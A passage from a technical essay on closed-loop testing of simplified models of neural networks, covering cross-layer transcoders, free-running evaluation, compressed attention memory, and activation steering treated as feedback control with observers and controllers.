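The likely cause is a sharp switch in GPT's behaviour. GPT mostly stays when the other agents form two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, but moves again when one group is larger by even the smallest amount the team tried. The model predicted each answer from similar arrangements, so it probably averaged answers from both sides of the switch. The low average error on controlled inputs did not reveal this problem, much as R² did not reveal the lag in P2.

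The team fixed the problem with a rule that sends nearly balanced arrangements to one predictor and all others to another. On 30 arrangements from real populations, the average predicted probability of staying fell from 13.2% to 3.3%, closer to GPT's actual rate of 0%.

They then froze both versions and compared them with 44 new GPT runs, which used new values of K and either 9 or 17 agents. The revision reduced the average error by 0.057 for the share of agents that moved and by 0.061 for the probability of staying. The error in final alignment, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.013. In some comparisons, the revised version was worse than the old one.

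The fix therefore improved the model's account of individual choices more than its prediction of the population's behaviour. The score covers only average choices and the final alignment, not how long the agents took to align, so a model could score well even if its agents reached the same alignment in a different way.

The experiment also only partly shows how useful the third level is. It revealed an error that the first two levels missed, and correcting that error helped in new runs. But the team stopped the models for centres and intervals before either could run a population, so we don't know whether they would have failed at that stage. They might not have, because in some loops, as with P1 and P3, feedback makes even a large error harmless.

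## What happens when a simplified generative model runs on its own output?

Text and image generators take their own output as input, so a simplified version can be tested in closed loop without a simulator, as long as it can generate by itself. Some of the most detailed explanations of language models can't generate by themselves, because they depend on activations copied from the original network.

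### Building a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a replacement model for a small language model with 18 layers. They kept its attention heads and swapped its MLP layers for a *cross-layer transcoder*. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer kind, each feature reads the network's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of the MLP there and at every later layer. The procedure goes like this:

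1. Run the original network on a large body of text, and record the input and output of every MLP layer.
2. At each layer, turn the input x into feature activations a = JumpReLU(Wx). W is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.
3. Add up the features from that layer and the layers below, each with learned weights, to get the imitated output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.
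4. In a copy of the network, use the imitated outputs in place of the real ones.

The largest version had ten million features, about 88 of which were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% across layers. It was trained only on inputs from the original network, but in the finished replacement model, the inputs to later layers also contain the errors of earlier layers.

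Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained sparse replacements for both the MLP and the attention layers of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network. In their causal tests, they altered features in a single position and recorded how the move probabilities changed. A full game would be a natural closed-loop test of such a model, since each move changes the next position.

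### Three tests for the same transcoders

There are three ways to test a set of transcoders in a language model, each harder than the one before:

- **One layer replaced.** The layers below are original, so the transcoder gets the inputs it was trained on. The layers above are original too, and may absorb part of its error.
- **All layers replaced on a fixed prefix.** Errors now build up from layer to layer, but the text is given, so a wrong prediction at one token doesn't affect the next.
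- **All layers replaced in free-running.** The model also reads the tokens it has chosen itself, so its errors can change the text as well as the activations.

Ameisen and colleagues' main agreement figure comes from a test on fixed prefixes, in which the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The team used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy prompts, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

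It is hard to tell from this figure how the replacement model would write. If the original gives its most likely token a probability below 80%, sampling picks a different one more than a fifth of the time, and two runs of the original soon diverge. Comparing a replacement model's text word by word with one recorded continuation would therefore penalise even a perfect copy. A fair free-running test compares many texts from each model and uses a second batch from the original to show how much difference to expect from chance.

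### Why error terms make a model exact but not independent

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local replacement model*. They run the original on the prompt and record, for every layer and position, how far the imitated MLP output is from the real one:

error = MLP(x) − transcoder(x)

They then add these *error terms* back to the imitated outputs. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors the network uses to rescale its internal state, at their values from the original run. On this prompt, every activation and output now matches the original exactly.

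Arithmetic guarantees the match, since transcoder(x) + error equals MLP(x) whatever the transcoder does. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error terms would then contain the whole MLP output, so the exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is any good. The share of the computation that runs through the error terms is more informative. In one example, a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost everything the team could trace at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't work out what led the model to refuse.

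Each error term is also specific to the input it was computed on. Suppose the MLP outputs 5 on the recorded prompt and the transcoder outputs 4.6, so the error term is 0.4. On another input, the MLP would output 7 and the transcoder outputs 5.8. Adding the old error term gives 6.2 instead of 7. When the model writes a new token, there is no recorded error term for that position. Someone could compute one by running the original model on the longer text, but then the original would be supplying the correct MLP output at every step, and the replacement model would not be running alone.

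Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate at one point and gets worse farther away. They measured this by making the same change inside both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over the following layers.

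### Scoring a whole answer

Circuit tests borrow activations as well, usually from a corrupted prompt, and they often score only the first token of the answer. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano used first tokens to find circuits for ten tasks, and then checked whether scoring complete answers would change the results. They did this in Qwen3-8B for four tasks:

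- doing arithmetic written in words
- writing a formula out in words
- turning words back into a formula
- naming the first term to calculate in a formula such as 6 + 2 * 5

The whole-answer score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer, minus the same average for the answer to the corrupted prompt. The team used it to measure how well each task's circuit works on the other tasks.

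The pattern barely changed for arithmetic in words and stayed broadly similar for the two conversion tasks, although the circuit for arithmetic in words did worse on those two than before. The clearest drop came on the first-term task, where most circuits from language tasks lost faithfulness of their outputs under patching. The correct answer in this task is "2 * 5", and a circuit can favour "2" over "6" without being able to produce the rest. When only the first token counted, a circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had seemed to do fairly well, scoring 0.35 against 0.57 for the task's own circuit.

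Kisako and colleagues divide each whole-answer score by the score of the task's own circuit. A drop in this ratio therefore means that the borrowed circuits got worse relative to the task's own circuit. It doesn't show whether the task's own circuit also got worse on longer answers.

A test that scores the whole answer still isn't free-running, because the model receives the correct "2" before it is scored on "*", even if it would have written "6". A free-running version would be awkward to set up, because every new token would need a counterpart in the corrupted run, and it isn't obvious what that should be once the model departs from the expected answer.

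### Four passes of an image generator

Diffusion models run in a short loop, which is easier to test. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, an open-weight image generator that needs only four denoising passes. The generator works on a *latent*, a compressed form of the image that a separate network then turns into pixels. Its first 19 blocks process image and text in separate streams, each with its own MLP. The team replaced both MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks with transcoders, 32 in all, and ran all four passes without error terms. They left the other three of these blocks and the 38 later blocks unchanged.

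In single layers, the normalised squared error was between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image stream and between 0.001 and 0.011 for the text stream. For the end-to-end test, the team generated images for 512 prompts and compared the final latents with the original model's. The cosine similarity averaged 0.784 (median 0.796), and the mean squared error averaged 0.479 (median 0.431).

If two latents have the same length, a cosine similarity of 0.784 means that the squared difference between them is about 43% of the squared length of either. This is a bigger error than the worst transcoder makes at its own layer, but one figure can't be calculated from the other. An MLP's output is only part of what enters the next block, which dilutes any error in it. But errors can build up over 16 blocks and then over four passes, and the unchanged blocks may shrink or magnify them. The experiment doesn't separate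 the effect of depth from that of repetition, though replacing the MLPs in a single pass, again without error terms, would help.

A second experiment gives some idea of what repetition does. Mazur and colleagues built a local replacement model, with error terms and frozen attention, for one pass at a time and left the other three passes to the original network. The only errors left were tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, yet the final latents still differed:

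| Pass replaced | Mean cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9854 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.9982 | 0.0031 |
| Third | 0.9997 | 0.00054 |
| Fourth | 1.0000 | 0.000079 |

Each extra pass after the replacement multiplied the squared error by roughly six to eight, so the error itself grew by a factor of about two and a half. If the rounding differences are about equally large in every pass, this factor is an estimate of ρ, the growth factor from the section on error growth, and is well above 1. The estimate applies only to very small errors and to this four-pass generator, since generators with more passes change the latent less in each one.

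The end-to-end score of 0.784 is hard to judge because the test has no baseline, such as the similarity between two images that the original model makes from the same prompt. In the ten examples that Mazur and colleagues show, the replacement model keeps the composition, the placement of objects and the style, and its errors are mostly in fine details. They conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for tracing circuits. That seems reasonable for questions about what appears where in a picture, but less so for questions about texture.

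The timing of an error also matters. When the team suppressed the text features for "cat" in the first two passes, the cat disappeared from 72% of 36 images. The same suppression in the last two passes never removed it. A transcoder error in the text stream could therefore change the subject of a picture if it occurs early but have no visible effect if it occurs late. A layer-level score averaged over all four passes would not distinguish early errors from late ones.

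### Low KL and answers that don't end

Three of the explanation studies above report scores for language or image generation. Only the diffusion study let its simplified model generate, and its loop had four passes. Three studies are too few to show how rare free-running tests are. For long text, the most useful evidence comes from compression research, where the simplified model has to be small but people don't need to understand it.

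In *Looped Latent Attention*, O'Neill and Reid (2026) compressed the memory of Ouro-1.4B, a language model that passes every token through the same 24 layers four times. To avoid recomputing them, transformers store a key and a value for each earlier token, the vectors that attention compares and copies. Ouro has to store four sets, one for each pass. O'Neill and Reid store a short summary of the four sets and rebuild approximate keys and values from it when computing attention. They don't change the network's own weights.

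They first trained the compressor by teacher forcing, mainly to reduce the KL divergence from the original's next-token probabilities. For comparison, they also trained compressors that work across attention heads instead of across the four repetitions. Four of the resulting models have almost the same KL on held-out text:

| Compressed across | Memory reduction | KL | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
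| Heads | 4× | 0.122 | 66% | 52% |
| Heads | 5.33× | 0.123 | 64% | 18% |
| Heads | 21.33× | 0.128 | 63% | 68% |
| Repetitions | 21.33× | 0.128 | 67% | 74% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, which O'Neill and Reid scored from the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, without having it write anything. GSM8K consists of school maths problems for which the model writes out a solution. The original model scores 68% on MMLU and 79% on GSM8K. On MMLU the four models score within four points of one another, as their similar KLs suggest. On GSM8K they range from 18% to 74%, far more than the sampling error of about five points for 100 problems. The tests also differ in subject, so free-running may not account for the whole gap. But a KL of 0.12 didn't determine how well a model could write out a solution.

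The harder problems of MATH-500 need longer answers, and some compressed models failed on them in a new way, by continuing to write without ever reaching a final answer. O'Neill and Reid attribute this to the same drift that affects imitation learning, where early errors lead the model into text unlike its training text.

They tested this explanation with a second stage of training. The compressed model writes its own solutions, the original gives its next-token probabilities at every point in them, and training adjusts the compressor to match. This is close to DAgger, with the original network as the expert. Nobody checks whether the solutions are correct. The results before and after this stage were:

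| Memory reduction | Correct before | Correct after | No answer before | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 46% | 70% | 21% | 6% |
| 4× | 43% | 66% | 15% | 3% |
| 5.33× | 53% | 69% | 12% | 3% |
| 10.67× | 65% | 69% | 9% | 7% |
| 21.33× | 66% | 62% | 11% | 5% |

(The original gets 74% right and gives no answer to 2%.)

At the three mildest levels of compression, training on the model's own text recovered most of the lost accuracy. At 21.33× compression, it reduced the number of missing answers but did not increase the number of correct ones. O'Neill and Reid infer that the smallest summaries had already lost information that the task needs. If so, explanations that have to be very simple may have the same limit, much like the tree that was too small for DAgger to help.

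The paper doesn't explain two puzzling results. Before the second stage, the most compressed models did best, and a table covering more tasks gives 72% at 3.2×, where this one gives 46%. The improvement at 4× is more than 20 points on about 200 problems, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

#### Accuracy by length

At 3.2×, O'Neill and Reid also grouped 300 answers from each model by length. The original's accuracy declined gradually as answers got longer, probably because harder problems need longer solutions. The teacher-forced model's accuracy fell much further below the original's as answers got longer, and its share of missing answers rose sharply in the longest group. After training on its own text, the compressed model stayed close to the original at every length.

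This fits the idea that errors build up, but failure itself partly determines length. A model that never finishes will fall in the longest group even if it made its mistake in the first sentence. Stopping both models at fixed points and letting the original finish the solution would show more directly when the solution goes wrong.

### KL on whose text?

The two stages of training use the same formula on different text. Write D(s) for the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original f and the simplified model g after a prefix s (the text so far). The two measures are then:

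KL on the original's prefixes = average of D(s) over texts written by f

KL on the simplified model's prefixes = average of D(s) over texts written by g

O'Neill and Reid average over the positions in each text first, and then over texts.

The first measure can miss anything that happens in text only the simplified model would write. It can also understate an error at a single important token. For example, suppose the original always ends an answer after 500 tokens, while the simplified model gives the end marker a probability of 50% there and matches the original everywhere else. D is 0.69 at that one position, which adds just 0.0014 to the average, but in free-running, half of the answers continue past the point where the original would stop.

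Training on the second measure covers the text that follows such a mistake. But if the original solves some problems by a method that the simplified model never starts, the average includes no prefixes from that method. The measure also gives a weaker guarantee for whole texts, because its bound on the difference between the two models' outputs grows in proportion to the text's length instead of the square root of that length.

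Neither measure shows whether the text is good. In the earlier example of alternating 0s and 1s, the original always flips the previous digit, and the copy fails to do so 1% of the time. The original would also flip a wrong digit, so D is 0.01 after every prefix, whichever model wrote it. Both measures are therefore 0.01, although about 29 of the copy's first 100 digits are wrong. Finding this kind of error requires scoring the finished texts, as O'Neill and Reid did when they counted correct and missing answers.

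## Does a more accurate explanation guide interventions better?

In the tests so far, the simplified model did the network's job itself. As the first section mentioned, an explanation can also guide edits to the network's activations while the original network keeps running. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to write more cheerfully. In the terms that Erramilli uses in *Mechanistic Tomography*, the loop has four parts:

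- The *plant* is the network's internal state, here the residual stream at one layer.
- The *observer* estimates from that state how cheerful the text will be. It could be a *probe*, a linear formula fitted to the activations of texts that people have labelled as cheerful or gloomy.
- The *controller* compares the estimate with the goal and chooses the size of the edit.
- The *actuator* is the direction in which the edit moves the activations.

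The simplest kind of activation steering adds the same vector every time, so it doesn't need an observer while the network runs. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, instead use feedback to steer pretrained language models. They edit each layer in proportion to the gap between the goal and the current estimate. They treat each layer's response as approximately linear, which lets them choose gains that balance the remaining error against the size of the edits. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies similar feedback to a network that controls a robot. It caps the steering signal because stronger edits made the robot worse at its tasks.

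### Where an observer has to be accurate

In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli works out how accurate the observer has to be when both the true quantity z and the estimate ẑ are linear in the internal state h, apart from a constant. Let β and β̂ be their weights on the coordinates of h. If every edit moves the state along one direction d, the loop can only reach states of the form h₀ + a d, where h₀ is the starting state and a is the total edit. At such a state, the estimate is wrong by

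z − ẑ = ( z(h₀) − ẑ(h₀) ) + a (β − β̂)·d

This is zero for every a only if the estimate is right at the start and the weights agree along d. If the controller can use several directions, the weights must agree along each of them. Errors in other directions have no effect, because the edits never move the state that way.

This condition can favour an observer that looks terrible on recorded data. Suppose the true quantity is z = h₁ + h₂. In ordinary text, h₁ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and h₂ has one of 1, and they vary independently. The edits change only h₁. Compare two observers:

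A: ẑ = 0.5h₁ + h₂

B: ẑ = h₁

On recorded text, A has an R² of 0.998 and B has an R² of 0.01. If the loop starts with h₁ and h₂ both at zero and the goal is 1, edits guided by A stop when 0.5h₁ reaches 1, which leaves the true value at 2. Edits guided by B stop when h₁ reaches 1, which leaves the true value at 1, as intended. A's only error is its weight on h₁, the variable being edited, and h₁ varies too little in ordinary text for that error to lower R² much.

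However, B works here only because h₂ starts at zero. If h₂ started at 0.8 with another prompt, B would miss the goal by 0.8. An observer that has to work for many prompts must either be accurate across ordinary activations or have its constant corrected for each prompt. So the result weakens the accuracy requirement for a single starting state, but much less for a chatbot that has to handle any conversation.

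*LiSeCo* (2024) uses linear probes to keep a language model's activations within a permitted region. It gives a stricter condition, under which control of the activations carries over to the text only if the linear relation learned from data holds throughout activation space. Erramilli's result suggests that a particular loop does not need this much, but the result assumes that the true relation is linear.

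### Three sources of error

What happens if the observer doesn't meet the condition? Let K be the controller's gain, and suppose one unit of edit moves the estimate by r and the true quantity by s. As in the first section, each step multiplies the estimated error by the pole, p = 1 − Kr. If the estimated error starts at E, it is p^T E after T steps, and the edits add up to (1 − p^T)E/r. The true quantity has moved by s times that total. If it started m above the estimate, the true error is now

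p^T E − m − (s/r − 1)(1 − p^T) E

The three terms are the remaining estimated error, the initial mismatch, and the mismatch between the observer's predicted response and the real one. The controller has access only to the first.

For example, take K = 0.35 and r = 0.85, the values in one of Erramilli's experiments, and run the loop for 15 steps. The goal is 1 and the estimate starts at 0, but the true value starts at 0.2. The pole is about 0.70, so the estimated error falls from 1 to 0.005. Judging by the observer, the loop has succeeded. How far off it really is depends on s:

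| True response s | Remaining estimated error | Starting mismatch | Response mismatch | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.005 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.195 |
| 1.02 | 0.005 | −0.2 | −0.199 | −0.394 |
| 0.68 | 0.005 | −0.2 | +0.199 | 0.004 |

(A negative error means that the true value has overshot the goal.)

The top row is the case from the first section, where the starting mismatch of 0.2 remains. In the bottom row, two errors cancel, so the loop reaches its goal almost exactly. But the cancellation depends on the goal. With a goal of 2, the same observer would leave a true error of about 0.21.

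A better controller can't fix these mismatches. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common steering methods act as *proportional* controllers, whose edits depend only on the current error. Under a constant disturbance, such a controller settles some distance from its goal. Adding an integrator removed this offset in the paper's tests on a randomly initialised 150-layer network and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. (Skifstad and colleagues point out that this method computes its edits in advance, so in practice it runs in open loop.) But an integrator adds up the estimated errors, not the true ones, so in the top row of the table it would bring the estimate to 1 and leave the true value at 1.2.

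### Testing the formula in small transformers

Erramilli tested the formula on transformers with two blocks. Each had learned to predict a number from two features, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 if present and 0 if absent:

y = 0.35x₁ + 0.25x₂ + γ x₁x₂ + noise

The two features' effects add when γ = 0, but when γ = 1.15 their combined effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Erramilli trained 12 transformers for each version, repeatedly edited the activations after the first block, and ran the second block on the result. The formula is only approximate here because the second block is nonlinear. For the largest changes, the output differed from a linear prediction by an average of 16.1% of the output's movement.

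Across a range of mismatches and goals, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.952 with the actual final error and had the right sign in 96.0% of cases. Erramilli compared the formula with two simpler predictors, rescaling each on 11 transformers and testing it on the remaining one. The average error was 0.063 for the full formula, 0.302 for the starting bias alone and 0.367 for the pole alone. Knowing how quickly the estimated error shrinks therefore did little to help predict where the loop would end up.

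The formula requires s, which Erramilli could measure by making small edits and recording the true quantity. These edits serve as excitation, and without them the response mismatch would go undetected. In the chatbot example, the true quantity cannot be read directly, so someone would have to score generated texts at several edit sizes.

A second experiment compared two explanations of the same transformers. The simpler observer used x₁ and x₂ separately, while the richer one also used their product. When the product mattered, the richer observer reduced the total squared error over the trajectory by 29.0%, from 2.632 to 1.870, and did better in 11 of the 12 transformers. When the effects were additive, there was no reliable difference (1.693 against 1.662).

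The 29.0% gain can't be credited to the more accurate explanation alone, because each observer also came with its own edit direction. When Erramilli paired the richer observer with the simpler one's direction, the error rose to 3.666, the worst result of the four combinations. In 10 of the 12 transformers, edits in that direction moved the richer observer's estimate the wrong way or not at all, so the loop was unstable. Many of these edits were also larger than any difference between the network's normal states, so Erramilli doesn't use the mixed pairs to rank the observers. They do show that improving the observer while keeping the old edit direction can make a loop worse.

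### Ten observers in the same loop

*Mechanistic Tomography* compares observers while keeping everything else fixed. Erramilli trained a small transformer on tokens generated by two independent *hidden Markov models*. In each, a hidden state changes at random over time and affects which tokens appear. One can calculate the exact probability of each hidden state from the tokens so far, so the observers can be compared with a correct answer. The goal was to control the transformer's internal estimate of one hidden state.

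The ten observers included the exact probabilities, a linear probe, noisy and coarse estimates, and a crude one based only on the latest token. Observers with larger errors generally gave larger control errors, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But some observers were deliberately poor, and a high correlation over such a wide range is little help in choosing between two good ones.

Among the most accurate explanations, the order sometimes reversed, and the linear probe controlled the transformer slightly better than the exact probabilities did. Erramilli's explanation is that the exact probabilities describe the process that generated the tokens, while the edits act on the transformer's own representation of that process. The probe may match that representation more closely. If so, it was the more accurate explanation of the network, though less accurate about the outside process. Similarly,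 a driving network may have a biased estimate of the car's distance from the kerb. Steering the network would then require an observer that tracks this estimate rather than the true distance.

Erramilli also tested for side effects by mixing half of the estimate for the other hidden state into the estimate of the target state, and mixing the edit directions in the same way. The mean squared error for the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, close to the 3.56 for unmixed control. But movement of the other state, which the edits were supposed to leave alone, rose from 0.037 to 0.079. This increase would not show up in a measurement of the target alone. As in the experiment with two features, the observer and the edit direction both changed, so the test doesn't show how much of the extra movement came from the observer.

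Erramilli is the only author of both papers, and all their closed-loop tests use small transformers trained on artificial data. *ObserverBench* lists controlling larger models during text generation as a test still to be done.

### Better predictions of an edit's effect

Erramilli's tests on pretrained language models are simpler. The observer predicts what several possible edits would do, someone applies the one that looks best, and there is no further feedback.

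One set of tests uses GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier research had found 13 attention heads that affect the choice of name. Three promote the correct name, eight act as backups, and two suppress names that other heads are copying. *Mechanistic Tomography* shows why an accurate explanation has to include how the heads interact. On one template, disabling the three main heads reduced the lead of the correct name by 0.463 logits, and disabling the eight backups reduced it by 0.350. The two effects add up to 0.813, but disabling both groups together reduced the lead by 1.869. If "Mary" started 1.5 logits ahead, an observer that added the separate effects would wrongly predict that "Mary" stays ahead of "John" when both groups are disabled.

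In *ObserverBench*, the task was to choose one combination of heads to disable so that the lead fell by a given amount on every prompt. Each observer learned from 160 combinations and then chose among new ones. Including interactions between the groups reduced the average error in predicting a combination's mean effect from 0.486 to 0.395, but the average amount by which the chosen combinations missed the goal barely changed, from 1.016 to 1.015 logits.

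The reason is that the observers predicted an edit's mean effect, while the score depended on each prompt. Suppose the goal is a drop of 1. An edit that always lowers the lead by 1 is perfect. An edit that lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest has the same mean but misses by 1 every time. Erramilli splits the average miss into two parts:

average miss = | mean effect − goal | + extra miss due to variation between prompts

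The observers with interactions chose edits with better means but more variation, and the two differences roughly cancelled. Even with the exact means, an observer would have picked the best edit in only 3 of 30 cases.

Erramilli therefore trained an observer to predict the average miss directly. In a follow-up on new prompts with a goal of 1 logit, its edits missed by 0.891, compared with 1.093 for a mean-effect observer that used the same features. Doing nothing would have missed by exactly 1, so using the mean-effect observer was worse than not intervening. The follow-up used this goal because a pilot had suggested that it would favour the new observer. With a goal of 0.5, the new observer still beat the mean-effect observer, but it missed by 46.2% more than doing nothing would have.

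The other set of tests uses Qwen2.5-7B and a copying task, in which the prompt pairs letters with colours and then repeats a letter. The edits disable different combinations of eight attention heads. Including interactions between pairs of heads reduced the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.040. Two observers included the same pair terms but were trained differently. The one trained on the average miss chose edits that missed the goal by 0.870, compared with 0.955 for the one trained on mean effects. The two observers did not clearly differ at the largest of the three goals.

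The Qwen results support training an observer on the quantity that matters for the decision. They don't show whether the large improvement in prediction led to better edits, because the test didn't compare the choices of mean-effect observers with and without pair terms. GPT-2 small, on one narrow task, is therefore the clearest case of better prediction without better choices.

An inaccurate observer is sometimes easy to repair. In the transformer trained on hidden Markov models, Erramilli used gradients to predict the effects of edits. Gradients describe very small changes, so they overestimated the effects of large edits. Multiplying all the predictions by one fitted number raised their average R² from 0.818 to 0.960, and calibrating with only eight test edits gave 0.948. This correction can't repair an observer that leaves out an interaction, because it rescales every predicted effect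 by the same factor.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it, though many people who steer language models use a probe's weights as the edit direction. Suppose h₂ contains only noise, and h₁ contains the same noise plus a signal that differs by 1 between cheerful and gloomy texts. The best probe is h₁ − h₂, because the subtraction cancels the noise. But if later layers respond only to h₁, an edit of length 1 in the probe's direction moves h₁ by just 0.71. The rest of the edit changes h₂, which has no effect on cheerfulness.

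The *mean difference* avoids this problem because it points from the average activation of gloomy texts to that of cheerful ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a noise-cancelling probe and the mean difference in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared edits that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for detection was.

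The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time. The sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but the truthfulness probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly. These edits were fixed, with no feedback. A closed loop could use the probe as the observer and the mean difference as the actuator, but the formula's r and s would then have to come from that pair.

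Features from sparse autoencoders show a similar split. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well the words that activate them match their apparent meaning, and on how much amplifying them promotes related words. Few features scored highly on both. One feature responded clearly to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Removing features with a low second score made steering two to three times as effective. That score needs only one run of the model per feature, so checking a feature's effect before using it takes little compute.

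Even an explanation based on interventions may not identify the best place for a different intervention. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. To locate a fact, they garbled the name of its subject, restored the original activations around one layer, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then changed the weights of a single layer to replace the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding where the fact seemed to be stored explained only another 0.1%. Edits worked well at almost every layer tested, so there wasn't much variation to explain, but this also means locating the fact wasn't necessary for changing it.

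The relationship isn't always this weak. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared how accurately probes detected a speaker's characteristics at each layer of two speech models with how much steering at that layer helped. The rank correlation was 0.004 for sex or gender in Whisper and 0.643 for age in HuBERT, where the best layer for probing was next to the best layer for steering. In cases like HuBERT's, an accurate probe can narrow the search for a good place to edit, but one has to try some edits to learn whether a new model behaves like HuBERT or like Whisper.

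## When does closed-loop agreement mislead?

A simplified model can pass a closed-loop test even though it works differently from the network, and then fail when the loop changes. A good model can also fail the test, because in some loops even two runs of the same network diverge.

### What strong feedback hides

Suppose a crosswind would push a car d metres off the centre of its lane, and a controller steers against the remaining offset y with gain K. Leaving out the time the loop takes to settle,

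y = d + g u

u = −K y

where g is how far one unit of steering moves the car. Solving these gives u = −K d / (1 + gK). Let the network have K = 100 and a simplified model K = 30. On a dry road, with g = 1 and d = 1, the network's command settles at −0.99 and the simplified model's at −0.97. They look almost the same, although the network reacts more than three times as strongly. On ice, with g = 0.01, the commands are −50 and −23, and the car ends up 0.50 m off centre with the network and 0.77 m with the simplified model.

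When gK is large, u is close to −d/g, which doesn't depend on the controller. Powers (1978) warned psychologists about this effect in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* and called it a behavioural illusion. In his example, a bird with eyes fixed in its head turns to follow a bug. The head's angle matches the bug's direction very precisely, but that precision comes from the geometry of the line of sight, and many different nervous systems would produce it. In Powers's experiments, people held a cursor steady against disturbances with a loop gain of typically at least 30, which put their movements within about 3% of −d/g. P1 and P3, the plants that behaved alike under unit feedback, show the same effect with plant and controller swapped.

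Correlations mislead for the same reason. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems can have near-zero correlation between variables with a strong causal link, and very high correlation between variables with no direct causal link. In the car example, the controller has no wind sensor, but its command closely follows the wind. The offset it responds to hardly changes. Someone studying the recording could easily conclude that the network detects wind.

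Fault detection has this problem too. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback weakens the effect of a fault and makes it harder to detect. In an example from *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024), reliably telling the candidate models apart required adding excitation for 400 steps.

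A copy can also pass because the environment never calls on some part of the network. Let x be the car's offset and w the wind's push at each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Suppose the network corrects half of the offset and also cancels the wind, which it estimates from the last movement that its own steering doesn't explain:

u(t) = −0.5x(t) − ŵ(t), where ŵ(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) − u(t−1)

The simplified model is just u(t) = −0.5x(t). In still air, ŵ is always zero, so the two trajectories are identical from every starting position, and more test drives in still air would not reveal a difference. In a steady wind of 0.1, the network brings the car back to the centre, but the simplified model leaves it 0.2 away.

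### A transcoder that memorises

Varying the environment catches errors like these only if they affect behaviour in the environments tried. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a small example of a transcoder that produces the right outputs by a different computation. The layer it imitates takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

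|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each number in the training inputs is either zero or drawn at random between −1 and 1. When trained on these inputs, the transcoder finds the same two features per number.

Olah then makes one input, p, come up repeatedly. Its first three numbers are 1 and the rest are 0. When p makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns a feature that recognises p and outputs p:

contribution to output = p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

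For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum on p is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it correctly adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. The original layer doesn't treat p specially and handles the three numbers separately. But training penalises active features, and the memorised version needs only one where the faithful version needs three. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of how often the input recurs and how strong the penalty is.

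The difference shows up when one input changes. If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.9, the original layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. With the ordinary features inactive, as they roughly were on p in Olah's example, the memorised feature gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. It is a wrong explanation of the layer because it makes each output depend on all three inputs. A loop that kept producing p exactly would never reveal this error.

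Olah proposes *Jacobian matching* as a remedy. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. For the three numbers in p, the original layer's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's table is all ones. Training adds a penalty for the squared difference between the tables. Computing whole tables would take a lot of compute, so the method compares how the two layers respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model this removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three numbers were still slightly off.

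Penalising mismatch in the Jacobian is essentially the derivative matching that Pfrommer and colleagues used to keep trajectories close. Olah lists two difficulties with it. A transcoder may learn to lower the penalty artificially, through features that have large weights but are barely active. And in a real network each neuron takes part in many features, so part of the Jacobian may be a by-product of this sharing that an explanation shouldn't copy. Olah adds that a transcoder has to match the network after every layer, which limits how far its computation can differ from the network's, and asks readers to treat all the claims as preliminary.

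### The dispute over subspace patching

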